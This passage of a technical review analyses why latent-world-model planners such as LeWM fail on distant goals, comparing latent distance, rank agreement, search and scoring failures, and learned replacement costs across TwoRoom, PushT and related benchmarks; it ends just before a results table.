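Suppose an object's position is an angle $x$ on a ring, and the latent has four coordinates: $\cos x$, $\sin x$, $\cos 3x$ and $\sin 3x$. There is no noise anywhere. The squared distance between two positions separated by an angle $\Delta$ is

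$$2(1 - \cos\Delta) + 2(1 - \cos 3\Delta).$$

| Separation | From the slow pair ($x$) | From the fast pair ($3x$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 120° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 180° | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

A planner whose object is 120° from the goal would have to accept a higher cost to bring it to 60°, so the planner is in a false basin like those on the maps by You and colleagues. Using only the slow pair puts all four separations in the right order.

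Jang and Ryoo's method would pick out that pair. If the object drifts by a random angle with a standard deviation of 20° per step, a linear prediction leaves 11.5% of the variance unexplained in the slow pair and 66.6% in the fast pair. Their model would treat most of the fast pair as noise, although it is an exact function of position. Klindt and colleagues' theorem relies on the same effect, that the nonlinear parts of a latent lose their correlation between views faster than the linear part.

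A projection's success therefore doesn't show that the directions it discarded were noise. In TwoRoom, the two accounts may well describe the same thing. SIGReg rewards variance in more directions than the dot has coordinates. The encoder has only the dot's position to work with, so it can produce that variance with functions of position that change quickly as the dot moves. Li and colleagues' attribution test is also consistent with this, since their network could rank endpoints from the residual alone.

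### Objects that dominate the image

Images in manipulation tasks contain several things that can move separately, so much of the distance between two latents can come from the wrong one. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *FF-JEPA*. They rendered a scene twice from the same starting state, once with only the object moved and once with only the robot moved. The *object weight* is the squared change in the latent in the first case divided by the squared change in the second. A weight of 1 means that an error in the object adds as much to the planner's distance as an equal error in the robot.

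They tested four world models on PushT and on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten kitchen tasks for a simulated robot arm. In PushT, they compared rotating the block by 15° with moving the pusher by 20 units, and in LIBERO-Goal, they moved an object or the arm's gripper by 4 cm. One model uses SIGReg, as LeWM does. SpecWM favours latents that change smoothly over time, and the inverse-dynamics model has to recover the action from its latents. DINO-WM uses a frozen vision encoder.

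| Model | PushT object weight | PushT score | LIBERO-Goal object weight | LIBERO-Goal probe $R^2$ | LIBERO-Goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 12.9 | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.61 | 6.8% |
| SpecWM | 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 66.0% |
| DINO-WM | 4.1 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 81.5% |
| Inverse dynamics | 2.8 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 89.0% |

The PushT score is the share of the target area that the block covers. The probe predicts the part of the objects' state that the arm's position doesn't explain.

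With SIGReg, an object error in PushT adds about 13 times as much to the planner's distance as a pusher error, but in the kitchen it adds only a hundredth as much as an arm error. The training loss does not distinguish prominent objects from important ones, and the block dominates the PushT image, as Masip and colleagues note, so visual prominence is a likely reason for the difference.

Ranking the four models by object weight matches their order of success on PushT but not on LIBERO-Goal, where SpecWM gives kitchen objects the largest weight but ranks third in success. Success on LIBERO-Goal follows the probe score. The SIGReg model's probe does worse there than guessing the mean, so that model's failure isn't a case of decodable but unusable information. A good object weight can't help the planner if the latent barely records the object.

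This evidence is correlational and covers four models per benchmark, with two training seeds each. The planner also aimed at a series of nearby subgoals, which a second network predicted from demonstrations. It needed a distance that was accurate only over short ranges, so the scores are only weak evidence of how object weight affects planning toward a distant goal.

### Four TwoRoom models with different distances

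If the geometry of the latents limits planning, models with better geometry should reach more of the far goals. Singh compared the released LeWM weights with three models from the reproduction. One-step error is relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, and lower is better. The rank correlation is between latent distance and true distance.

| Model | One-step error | Rank correlation | Change in mean latent distance, 80–300 units | Far goals reached |
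|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model with altered settings | 0.829 | 0.872 | +38.6% | 80% |
| Early model with standard settings | not reported | 0.846 | +34.9% | 66% |
| Corrected model | 0.116 | 0.445 | −3.3% | 26% |
| Released LeWM | 0.410 | 0.423 | −2.2% | 14% |

The models that succeed more often on far goals also have higher rank correlations. Far-goal success doesn't follow prediction accuracy, since the model with the largest known prediction error did best by a wide margin. For goals 25 steps ahead, success does rise with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. An accurate predictor seems to help when the goal is close enough for the distance to work.

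Four models are weak evidence, and each comes from a single training seed. The two worst differ by 0.022 in correlation and by six goals out of fifty, so the result is effectively a contrast between two good models and two bad ones. Singh doesn't claim to know why the distance saturates.

The good and bad models also differ in how Singh prepared their data. The early models received only one of the five actions in each block, and their pixels and actions were unnormalised. The corrected model received all five actions and normalised inputs, as LeWM does. Singh's follow-up reports that both early models used a single context frame, but the earlier reproduction study lists three for the early model with standard settings. If the earlier study is right, context length can't explain the difference between the good and bad models.

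The early model with standard settings and the corrected model are the most useful pair to compare. They share a regularizer weight, learning rate, seed and number of epochs, and linear probes recover position equally well from both ($R^2$ of 0.9977 and 0.9971). Yet one reached 66% of the far goals and the other 26%, so the regularizer weight can't be the whole explanation.

What did change is how widely the latents spread. Singh measured the *effective rank*,

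$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal direction $j$. It is 192 if all directions vary equally and 1 if only one varies. The early model had an effective rank of 18.6 and the corrected model 67.8. In the follow-up, Singh suggests that the extra dimensions dilute the distance. But effective rank doesn't distinguish noise from curvature. The ring in the example above has an effective rank of 4, though a single angle determines everything.

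The missing actions may explain the difference. With four of five actions unknown, the predictor can't tell exactly where the dot will be, so functions that change quickly with position are hard to forecast and the prediction loss penalises them. With all five actions known, these functions become nearly as easy to forecast as slow ones, and SIGReg can spread the latents over more directions with little increase in prediction loss. This would account for the early model's lower effective rank and better distance, but comparing the two models can't confirm it, because pixel and action normalisation also changed between them.

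The effective ranks also need some caution because they depend on the stored statistics of the normalisation layer just before the latent. Updating those statistics, without changing any weights, raised one rank from 11.9 to 18.6 and the other from 16.5 to 67.8.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Encoding many scenes that share a task state but differ in everything else would isolate what the other content contributes to the latents. In Cube, a researcher could fix the cube, move the arm through its range, and compare the spread of the latents with the spread when the cube moves too. Masip and colleagues' test does this for one small movement at a time. Because the planner's goals are far away, the comparison also needs to cover large movements.

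Distinguishing noise from nonlinear functions of position requires a different test. The simplest is to refit Jang and Ryoo's model with the actions included and a nonlinear predictor in place of the matrix $A$. Directions that encode functions of position should then become predictable, but noise would not. A flexible regression from the true state to the residual would do the same on PushT or Cube, where, unlike in TwoRoom, we don't know the answer in advance.

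Finding the cause of the saturation requires retraining. Researchers could separately vary the regularizer weight and the number of actions given to the predictor, use several seeds for each setting, and measure how far latent distance keeps rising with the length of the shortest route. If the distance still levels off when the regularizer is only just strong enough to prevent collapse, the variance requirement isn't the main cause. If supplying the missing actions alone brings the plateau back, the prediction loss contributes more to the saturation than it does in either Singh's or Jang and Ryoo's account.

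## Does the cost put the better plan first?

A distorted distance does no harm if better candidate plans still get lower costs, but comparing distances between pairs of frames can't show whether they do. A more direct test is to rank the same candidate plans by the planner's cost and then by how far from the goal each plan ends up when run in the simulator.

### Ranking the same candidates twice

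The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If candidate $i$ takes place $a_i$ in one ranking and $b_i$ in the other, and there are no ties among the $N$ candidates, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give a $\rho$ of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. $\rho$ depends on the whole ranking, but the planner uses only the top of it. If a cost puts the best of 300 candidates last and orders the other 299 perfectly, $\rho$ is still 0.98. Li and colleagues therefore also report the percentile of the truly best candidate in the planner's ranking.

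Their audit covers the 100 longer-distance TwoRoom cases, with 300 random action sequences for each. The true ranking orders the sequences by the length of the shortest walkable route from each endpoint to the goal.

| Cost | Rank correlation with the remaining route | Percentile of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Full latent distance | 0.018 | 31.7 |
| Decoded position | 0.860 | 0.6 |

Ranking by decoded position typically puts the best candidate second out of 300, while ranking by latent distance puts it around 95th. A random ranking would put it around 150th on average, so latent distance carries some information, but its correlation is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.053 to 0.088). The table covers one model. Across all three, the average correlation for latent distance was 0.007.

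Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between latent distance and state distance in TwoRoom, much higher than 0.018. They compared random pairs of frames, many of them close together, and latent distance tracks state distance at short range. In the audit, every candidate starts at a walking distance of at least 120 pixels from the goal, and random actions partly cancel out, so most endpoints probably lie on the plateau that Singh measured. For nearby TwoRoom goals, Wang and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.549 on another LeWM model.

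### Agreement during the search

The planner soon stops using purely random candidates, so Wang and colleagues define two measures. *Plan-Real Spearman* is the rank correlation over 64 random plans, averaged over 30 pairs of start and goal. *CEM-stage Spearman* is the same correlation at three points in a search: the first round, the middle, and the 30 elites of the last round. On PushT, the true cost is the distance between the final and goal states over seven simulator coordinates, which include the pusher's velocity.

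The table gives the CEM-stage results on PushT, averaged over 15 pairs. DA-LeWM is a version of LeWM whose training also includes predicting actions.

| Version of LeWM | First round | Middle | Final elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 |
| Must recover the action between two latents | 0.523 | 0.261 | −0.089 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 |
| All four added training tasks | 0.515 | 0.249 | −0.010 |
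| No SIGReg | 0.029 | −0.017 | −0.102 |

The model without SIGReg has collapsed, so its costs are nearly equal from the start. For the other four models, the cost's ranking of plans agrees moderately with their actual quality at the start, but not at all by the end. The added training tasks improve the ranking of random plans but not of the final elites.

Some decline is inevitable, because after thirty rounds of selection for low latent cost, the remaining candidates are so similar that they would be hard to rank even with a good cost. Their order also doesn't affect the plan, which averages all the elites equally. But the low values suggest that more rounds would help little, since the planner would be choosing among these candidates almost at random.

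The collapse isn't universal. On Reacher, agreement for standard LeWM fell from 0.468 to 0.220, and the other versions that had not collapsed ended between 0.10 and 0.23. The measure doesn't work at all on Cube, because random actions often miss the cube. Many candidates, and sometimes all of them, then leave it in exactly the same place and tie.

Agreement on random plans also does not determine success. The action-recovery version and DA-LeWM have almost the same Plan-Real Spearman on PushT (0.420 and 0.412), but their success rates are 64.0% and 92.7%. For PushT goals 50 steps ahead, Li and colleagues found that adding a learned term to the cost raised the rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.82 but raised success only from 40.0% to 52.7%.

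Measuring rank agreement also requires a simulator that can restart from the same state for every candidate. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) proposes an indirect score that needs no environment and takes about seven seconds per model. The score combines measurements of the encoder, predictor, planner and task tolerance, and its correlation with planning success is 0.90.

### Choosing from the planner's own candidates

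Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, checked whether the final ranking matters in practice. They used DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which share a frozen image encoder but have different predictors, and executed 64 candidates from the first and last rounds of a small search. Their measure is *normalised regret*,

$$\mathrm{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \left(J_i^{\text{top}} - J_i^{\text{best}}\right)}{\sum_i \left(J_i^{\text{mean}} - J_i^{\text{best}}\right)},$$

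where $J_i$ is the true distance from the goal in episode $i$ for the candidate with the lowest planning cost, for the best candidate, and on average over all candidates. It is 0 if the planner always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick.

For JEPA-WM, regret rose from 0.39 in the first round to 0.61 in the last on PointMaze, and from 0.31 to 0.58 on PushT. On Wall, a two-room task like TwoRoom, it hardly changed (0.37 to 0.38). On a task where a robot arm reaches past a wall, it rose from 0.34 to 0.94, close to the regret of a random pick.

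They also compared this small search of 320 sequences with the full search of 9,000. On PointMaze, without replanning:

| Search | Some final candidate succeeds | Lowest-cost candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| Full | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

After the small search, choosing by cost beats choosing at random by 22 points. After the full search it makes no difference, because the search has already used the cost to determine where the candidates cluster. In 16% of episodes, a successful candidate remains but doesn't have the lowest cost. Replanning recovers most of that loss and raises success with the full search to 91.0%. The success rate can therefore be high even when choosing among the final candidates by cost is no better than choosing at random.

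### A sufficient condition for the right order

Two things can spoil the ranking: the encoder may distort distances, or the predictor may put a candidate's final latent in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues combine both in a bound. Let $c$ be the true distance between a plan's final state and the goal, and $\hat c$ the latent distance that the planner computes, without squaring. Suppose that

- the encoder stretches every relevant distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, so that a true distance $c$ becomes a latent distance between $\mu c$ and $Lc$;
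- the predicted final latent is never more than $\epsilon$ from the latent of the state that the plan really reaches.

By the triangle inequality, the prediction error can change the latent distance to the goal by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. Hence

$$\mu c - \epsilon \;\le\; \hat c \;\le\; Lc + \epsilon .$$

Plan $i$ is sure to have a lower cost than plan $j$ if the highest possible cost of $i$ is below the lowest possible cost of $j$, which means

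$$\mu c_j > L c_i + 2\epsilon .$$

With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, a plan that ends 10 units from the goal has a cost of at most $2 \times 10 + 1 = 21$. A plan that ends $c$ units away has a cost of at least $c - 1$, so the first plan is certain to have the lower cost only if $c$ is above 22. A plan that ends 15 units away could have a lower cost than the first.

Most of that gap comes from the encoder. A perfect predictor would lower the threshold from 22 to 20, while an undistorted encoder would lower it to 12. Prediction error matters more close to the goal, where a plan ending 1 unit away is certain to beat only plans ending more than 4 units away, and half of that 4 comes from $\epsilon$. As the search converges, the candidates' true distances get closer together, until few pairs are far enough apart to meet the condition. This matches the falling agreement on PushT.

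Singh's measurements in TwoRoom give a lower bound on the distortion. Pairs less than 20 units apart had an average latent distance of 15.92, so at least one pair's distance was scaled by a factor of 0.80 or more. Pairs more than 150 units apart averaged 19.93, so at least one was scaled by 0.13 or less. If the constants must hold across the whole arena, $L/\mu$ is at least 6. Even with perfect prediction, the bound guarantees only that a plan ending 20 units from the goal ranks ahead of plans ending more than about 120 units away.

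The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a cost to rank candidates well. Wang and colleagues tested a weaker version on PushT that uses each candidate's own error instead of the worst case. For standard LeWM, only 29% of candidate pairs met it. That guarantees only that the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order is above −0.42. The actual difference was 0.24, so about 62% of pairs were in the right order. The bound shows what can go wrong but is far too loose to predict how well a real model ranks candidates.

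Zhang and Li's experiments can separate the two sources of error. They rescored the final candidates, replacing each predicted latent with the encoding of the image the candidate actually produced. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM's regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the misranking came from the predictor. On PushT, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so a perfect predictor would hardly help the planner choose among its final candidates there.

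### Misranked candidates and missing ones

A planner can also fail because none of its candidate plans is good. To see how often this happens in TwoRoom, Li and colleagues recorded the 300 candidates in the last iteration of each search and ran them all in the simulator. They did this for three models, with 100 cases per model and two rounds of planning per case. They ran the whole test once with latent distance as the cost and once with their trajectory reachability model, which is learned from time gaps. This gave 360,000 outcomes.

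They call a good candidate *missing* if even the best one brings the dot no more than 16 pixels closer to the goal, measured along the walkable route. If the best candidate does better than that, but the one with the lowest cost ends more than 16 pixels farther from the goal than the best one does, the planner has *misranked* them. In all other cases, the planner's choice is near the best available.

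| Cost that guided the search | Cost that picks from the last round | Missing | Misranked | Near-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | Latent distance | 26.7% | 61.3% | 12.0% |
| Latent distance | Learned cost | 26.7% | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| Learned cost | Latent distance | 0.3% | 26.8% | 72.8% |
| Learned cost | Learned cost | 0.3% | 31.8% | 67.8% |

Better selection alone did not solve most of the problem, even though misranking is more than twice as common as missing candidates in the top row. Li and colleagues tested this by letting the simulator pick the candidate with the shortest remaining route each time the planner ran. This perfect selection raised success from 7.0% to only 20.7% (62 of 300 attempts) when latent distance produced the candidates, and from 97.0% to 99.3% when the learned cost produced them.

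The reason is that the cost selects the elites in every round, so after nine rounds of bad elites, the tenth has few good candidates to choose from. The cost is therefore also part of the reason that candidates are counted as missing. At the start of an attempt, the best of 300 candidates from a search with latent distance brought the dot 38 pixels closer to the goal on average, compared with 128 pixels for the learned cost. Sampling more candidates doesn't close this gap. With 1,000 candidates per round, the best candidate under latent distance brought the dot 46 pixels closer, compared with 92 pixels under the learned cost with only 50 candidates.

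When a search with the learned cost has already gathered good candidates, latent distance picks a near-best one slightly more often than the learned cost does, but its average loss is larger (13.3 pixels against 8.7). Latent distance harms planning mostly at the earlier stage, by guiding the search toward the wrong candidates.

### Failures of the search itself

In other tasks, the planner seems to fail because of its search, even when the cost is adequate. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use tasks with a known working action sequence and compute the planner's cost for that sequence. If it has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, they count a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the sequence if it had sampled it. Otherwise they count a *scoring failure*.

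| Task | Model | Search failures |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 29 of 34 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 23 of 28 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 19 of 25 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 0 of 67 |

In Metaworld, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, the cost works well when it is computed from images of what really happened. It then gave a randomly chosen success a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When it was computed from the model's predictions, it did so 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The known solutions, whose real cost is zero, had an average predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the planner's choices.

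Jia and colleagues explain this as the *optimizer's curse*. If every cost contains some random error, the lowest of thousands of costs probably belongs to a candidate whose error lowered its cost. A larger search then finds larger errors. Quadrupling the size of the search raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96, but on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 of 112.

However, the cost may still be at fault when a failure is classed as a search failure in this sense. Each known solution ends at the goal, so a perfect predictor would give it a cost of zero, and a failed candidate could match that only if its final image looked the same to the encoder. The test can therefore detect when bad predictions cause misranking, but not when the cost has false basins that trap the search far from the goal. In You and colleagues' TwoRoom experiment with the simulator as predictor, the recorded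 actions would have reached each of the 25-step goals at zero cost. All 16 failures would therefore count as search failures, although You and colleagues traced them to the shape of the latent distance. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a search label doesn't mean the cost ranks all candidates correctly.

The same ambiguity affects *IMWM* (2026), in which a planner with perfect dynamics barely improved on one with a learned predictor and did worse on one task. The paper attributes the remaining failures to search. Perfect dynamics rule out prediction errors, but the failures could still come from the search or the cost.

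Stronger evidence that the search is at fault comes from keeping the cost and changing how the planner samples. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that these predictors take actions in blocks of five, while the planner draws all five independently. Independent actions largely cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, about half the 0.89 in the recorded PushT data. Most random plans therefore make the pusher jitter without going far.

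Their planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times, with the same model, cost and number of candidates. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without a better model or cost. Allowing for sampling error, the lower limit is 38%. The share of failures avoided was 74% on the two navigation tasks and 34% on PushT.

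This doesn't show that the cost was good in those episodes, since a better cost might have made many of them succeed too. Most of the models were also close to their ceiling, so there were few failures to explain. On the far goals in TwoRoom, however, Li and colleagues' planner reached about nine goals in ten once it measured distance only in the probe subspace, even though it also samples every action separately. Poor sampling therefore can't be the main reason it failed with the full distance.

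### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

Even the true distance to the goal can be a bad cost if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners that predict five control steps ahead on sixteen Metaworld tasks. One experiment replaced the learned world model with the simulator, and latent distance with the true distance from the hand and objects to their targets. Success was 92% for targets five steps ahead and 41% for those twenty steps ahead. With the learned model and latent distance, success at twenty steps was 40%.

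Neither the encoder nor the predictor can explain that drop. Progress often requires a detour, as when a gripper has to move into position before it can grasp. In a five-step rollout, the detour appears to move away from the goal because its benefit comes later. A planner that ranks candidates perfectly by distance at step five can still rank them badly by their chance of completing the task.

Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how many steps ahead the learned models rank an expert's actions above at least 90% of random alternatives. With five-step rollouts, the limit was five to ten steps, while the tasks take 16 to 53. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this limit. Using thirty-step rollouts instead of five-step ones raised success on whole tasks from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation, and giving the planner an expert's subgoals five steps apart raised success to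 76%.

A planner with a short rollout can still reach distant goals. In TwoRoom, Singh's planner looked only 25 steps ahead, yet with decoded position as its cost it reached most goals 100 steps away. Much of that arena is open space, where moving closer to the goal is usually progress.

Timing can also cause a mismatch. Many planners score the state at the end of a rollout but carry out only the first few actions before replanning, so the agent may never reach the state that was scored. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that scoring the state at the moment of replanning repaired LeWM-style models on PushT and TwoRoom. This timing mismatch can't explain Li and colleagues' results, because their agent carries out all 25 actions of each plan.

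Correcting the timing wasn't enough on a version of TwoRoom with a misleading layout. A planner using the best cost that Vesessook and Yang computed from the latents reached 26.5% of goals, while one that steered through intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

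## Changing the cost and leaving the model alone

Replacing the planning cost while the encoder and predictor stay frozen is both a repair and a test of the frozen model. If success jumps, the latents must already have distinguished the states that matter, and the predictions must have been accurate enough to plan with. If success doesn't improve, the fault may lie in the latents, the predictions, the search or the new cost itself.

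A latent can record where the dot is without recording how many steps away another place is. A cost learned from recorded routes adds this information from outside the model. Its success therefore shows that the latents identify states well enough, but not that the model already contained the way around the wall.

### Decoded position and reweighted coordinates

The simplest replacement cost is the distance between decoded positions, which reached 94.2% on the 40 matched TwoRoom cases of Li and colleagues. They also tried smaller changes that only reweight the latent's coordinates. The table gives results for their 100 longer-distance cases, averaged over three LeWM models. Rank agreement is the correlation with the length of the remaining route.

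| Cost | Labels used to fit it | Success | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full latent distance | None | 7.0% | 0.007 |
| Standardised latent distance | None | 3.3% | 0.007 |
| Weighted absolute differences | True route lengths | 15.3% | 0.354 |
| Weighted squared differences | True route lengths | 21.3% | 0.279 |
| Decoded position | Known positions | 93.3% | 0.857 |
| Network trained on time gaps | Time order of frames | 97.0% | 0.678 |
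| Network trained on route lengths | True route lengths | 99.3% | 0.908 |

Standardising the coordinates could hardly have helped, because SIGReg already pushes each one towards a variance of one. The result for the weighted costs is more informative, because they were fitted to the true route lengths, with a separate weight for each coordinate, and still failed on about four cases in five.

Weights on single coordinates can't isolate a direction that runs diagonally across them. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, and the differences from the goal are $d_1$ and $d_2$. The position error is $p = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt2$, and something irrelevant is $n = (d_1 - d_2)/\sqrt2$. A weighted squared distance then equals

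$$w_1 d_1^2 + w_2 d_2^2 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}\,(p^2 + n^2) + (w_1 - w_2)\,pn .$$

The position error and the irrelevant part get the same weight whatever $w_1$ and $w_2$ are. Unequal weights only add a cross term, which can raise or lower the cost depending on the signs of $p$ and $n$. A cost that doesn't depend on $n$ has to combine the coordinates before squaring, as a probe does.

With 192 coordinates the problem is similar. The weight on a unit direction $u$ is $\sum_j w_j u_j^2$, so if $u$ is spread over many coordinates, its weight is close to the average of all the weights. SIGReg does not push position to line up with single coordinates, because its penalty is the same after any rotation. The measured 21.3% suggests that some coordinates carry more position than others, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

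Distance within the probe subspace uses only a linear map of the latents, and it reached 92.7% on the same 100 cases, so the failure of the weighted costs doesn't mean that the cost has to be nonlinear.

### Learning how many steps apart two states are

A probe needs known positions, which a robot with only a camera may not have. A recorded episode always has an order, though, and the number of steps between two of its frames says something about how hard it is to get from one to the other. The trajectory reachability model of Li and colleagues learns from these time gaps. It is a small network, or *head*, that takes two latents and outputs a single non-negative number:

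$$m(z_i, z_j) = \mathrm{Softplus}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}\big([\,z_i,\; z_j,\; z_i - z_j,\; |z_i - z_j|\,]\big)\Big) \approx \frac{|t_i - t_j|}{224},$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the frames' positions in the same episode and 224 is only a scaling constant. The MLP has two hidden layers of 256 units, which makes about 263,000 weights, and it trains on 100,000 pairs of encoded frames. During planning, $m(\hat z_H, z_g)$ replaces the squared distance, and the rest of the planner stays the same.

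The 97.0% in the table comes from heads whose training data could include the episodes that supplied the test cases. Without those episodes, success was 96.7%, compared with 7.0% for the full latent distance. The three models reached 99, 96 and 95 out of 100 goals each, up from 16, 5 and 0. Success on goals across the wall rose from 4.0% to 94.7%. The same method raised PLDM's success rate from 32.7% to 84.0%.

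As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same network on the same pairs with the time gaps shuffled. Success was 0% on every LeWM and PLDM model. With shuffled gaps, the network can do little better than give every pair about the same number, so its ranking is arbitrary. It also loses the short-range accuracy that the plain distance had. The gain therefore comes from the time gaps, not from adding a network.

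Long gaps between the paired frames matter most. On the 40 matched cases, heads trained on pairs from anywhere in an episode reached 97.5%, but heads trained on the same number of pairs, all at most 50 steps apart, reached only 36.7%. This makes sense if the difficulty is comparing states that are all far from the goal. The number of distinct frames also has a large effect. On one model, 100,000 randomly chosen pairs gave 42.5% when they came from 20,000 frames and 90.0% when they came from 100,000 frames.

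The time gap between two recorded states is only an upper limit on the fewest steps between them, because the agent may have wandered. It seldom did in TwoRoom, because the recordings come from a noisy controller that heads for the door and then for its target, as *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* describes. Time gaps therefore closely track the length of the shortest route, with a rank correlation of 0.883 over all pairs and 0.779 over pairs that require the door. Time gaps from an aimless agent would probably be worse labels.

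Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, use only the order of frames instead of the size of the gap. They train a small map $f$ on three frames from one episode, an anchor, a frame $k$ steps later, and another $\Delta$ steps after that. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big), \qquad d(a,b) = \alpha\,\lVert f(a) - f(b)\rVert_2 ,$$

with a fixed margin $m$ and a learned scale $\alpha$. It is zero once the later frame is farther from the anchor than the nearer one by at least the margin.

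| Task | Plain latent distance | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 18.0% | 58.7% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% |
| PushT | 40.0% | 51.3% |

The Cube result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the cost, because Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon there from four predictor steps to two. They found that success also depends on which predicted states the planner scores. Averaging the learned distance over the whole rollout instead of over its last states cut Cube success to 4.0%. They suggest that this average penalises states the arm must pass through as it prepares to grasp, because those states look far from the goal.

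Both of these costs treat the trip from A to B like the trip from B to A. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses a cost with a direction:

$$d(s, g) = \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert_2 + \max_k \,\max\big(0,\; \psi_k(s) - \psi_k(g)\big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned features. If one feature $\psi_k$ is 3 at $s$ and 1 at $g$ and the others are equal, the trip from $s$ to $g$ costs 2 more than the trip back. That could help when an action is hard to undo. In TwoRoom, where the dot can turn around at any time, there is little for it to add.

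A cost can also come from reinforcement learning. Sommer and Schilling trained a value function that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. With it, most of the planners they tried solved nearly all TwoRoom goals 25 steps ahead, despite very different search rules and amounts of computation.

### Near in space and near in steps

Singh built an accurate reproduction of LeWM, trained a similar head for it on time gaps, and compared that head with decoded position on goals 100 steps ahead. The wall ratio in the table is the average cost for pairs on opposite sides of the wall divided by the average cost for same-room pairs a similar straight-line distance apart.

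| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Wall ratio | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Head trained on time gaps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

Decoded position measures straight-line distance almost perfectly, but the planner does better with the head. The wall is a likely reason. Straight-line distance is the same whether or not the wall is in the way, but the head's cost is 24% higher when it is. The head assigns about 45 steps both to a point 40–60 units from the goal across the wall and to a point 60–80 units away in the goal's own room. A planner using decoded position would always choose the point across the wall.

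A usable cost must therefore give the variables that matter enough weight to affect the ranking and combine them into the right relation between states. Decoding position gives it enough weight, but the resulting cost compares states by *proximity*, or distance in space. Proximity approximates reachability well in an open room but poorly near a wall.

In TwoRoom the weight accounts for most of the improvement. On the single model tested, decoded position reached 44 of 50 goals, 31 more than latent distance, and the head reached 49. Singh points out that success rises with the wall ratio across all three costs. But latent distance's ratio is only 4% below that of decoded position, so the ratio can't explain why latent distance does so badly. The plateau is a much better explanation.

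Li and colleagues' results agree with this. Of their 100 longer-distance cases, 47 required going through a door, yet distance in the probe subspace, which ignores the wall, reached 92.7%, only four points below the head. The planner's 25-action rollouts often get through the door anyway.

Reachability should matter more when a route needs several detours. Li and colleagues built TopoNav, a task with such routes, on a grid with two walls whose openings are at opposite ends. Their head reached 87.5% of goals, compared with 15.0% for latent distance and 95.6% for true route length. They don't report straight-line position on this task, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the relation between states.

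The benefit of a good cost also holds for distant goals. With the head, Singh's planner reached 98% of goals both 25 and 100 steps ahead. With 50 actions instead of 150 for the far goals, it still reached 92%, compared with 20% using latent distance.

### Shortest paths between recorded latents

You and colleagues obtain a similar relation without time order, positions or any training. They start from their account of the latents as a bent surface, on which straight lines are reliable only between neighbours. Their cost adds up short hops along the surface:

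1. Encode 5,000 random training frames. These latents $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are the nodes of a graph.
2. Link two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and give the link a length equal to their straight-line distance.
3. If the graph falls into separate pieces, join them by the shortest available links.
4. Compute the shortest path $D_{ij}$ between every pair of nodes and store it.
5. During planning, attach the predicted latent $q$ and the goal latent $g$ to their four nearest nodes each, and take the shortest total:

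$$C(q,g) = \min_{i,j}\big[\, \lVert q - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g \rVert \,\big].$$

If $q$ and $g$ are neighbours, the cost is the distance between them. The dot can't be inside the wall, so no latents are recorded there. As long as every link is short, a path from one room to the other has to go through latents recorded in the doorway. The graph can therefore reflect the detour even though it contains no information about time.

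The table gives success for the farthest goals in each task, 75 steps ahead in TwoRoom and 100 in the others. All TwoRoom goals are across the wall. The third column uses the same nodes but joins them with straight lines. For the last column, You et al. replaced the predictor with the simulator on a third of the cases.

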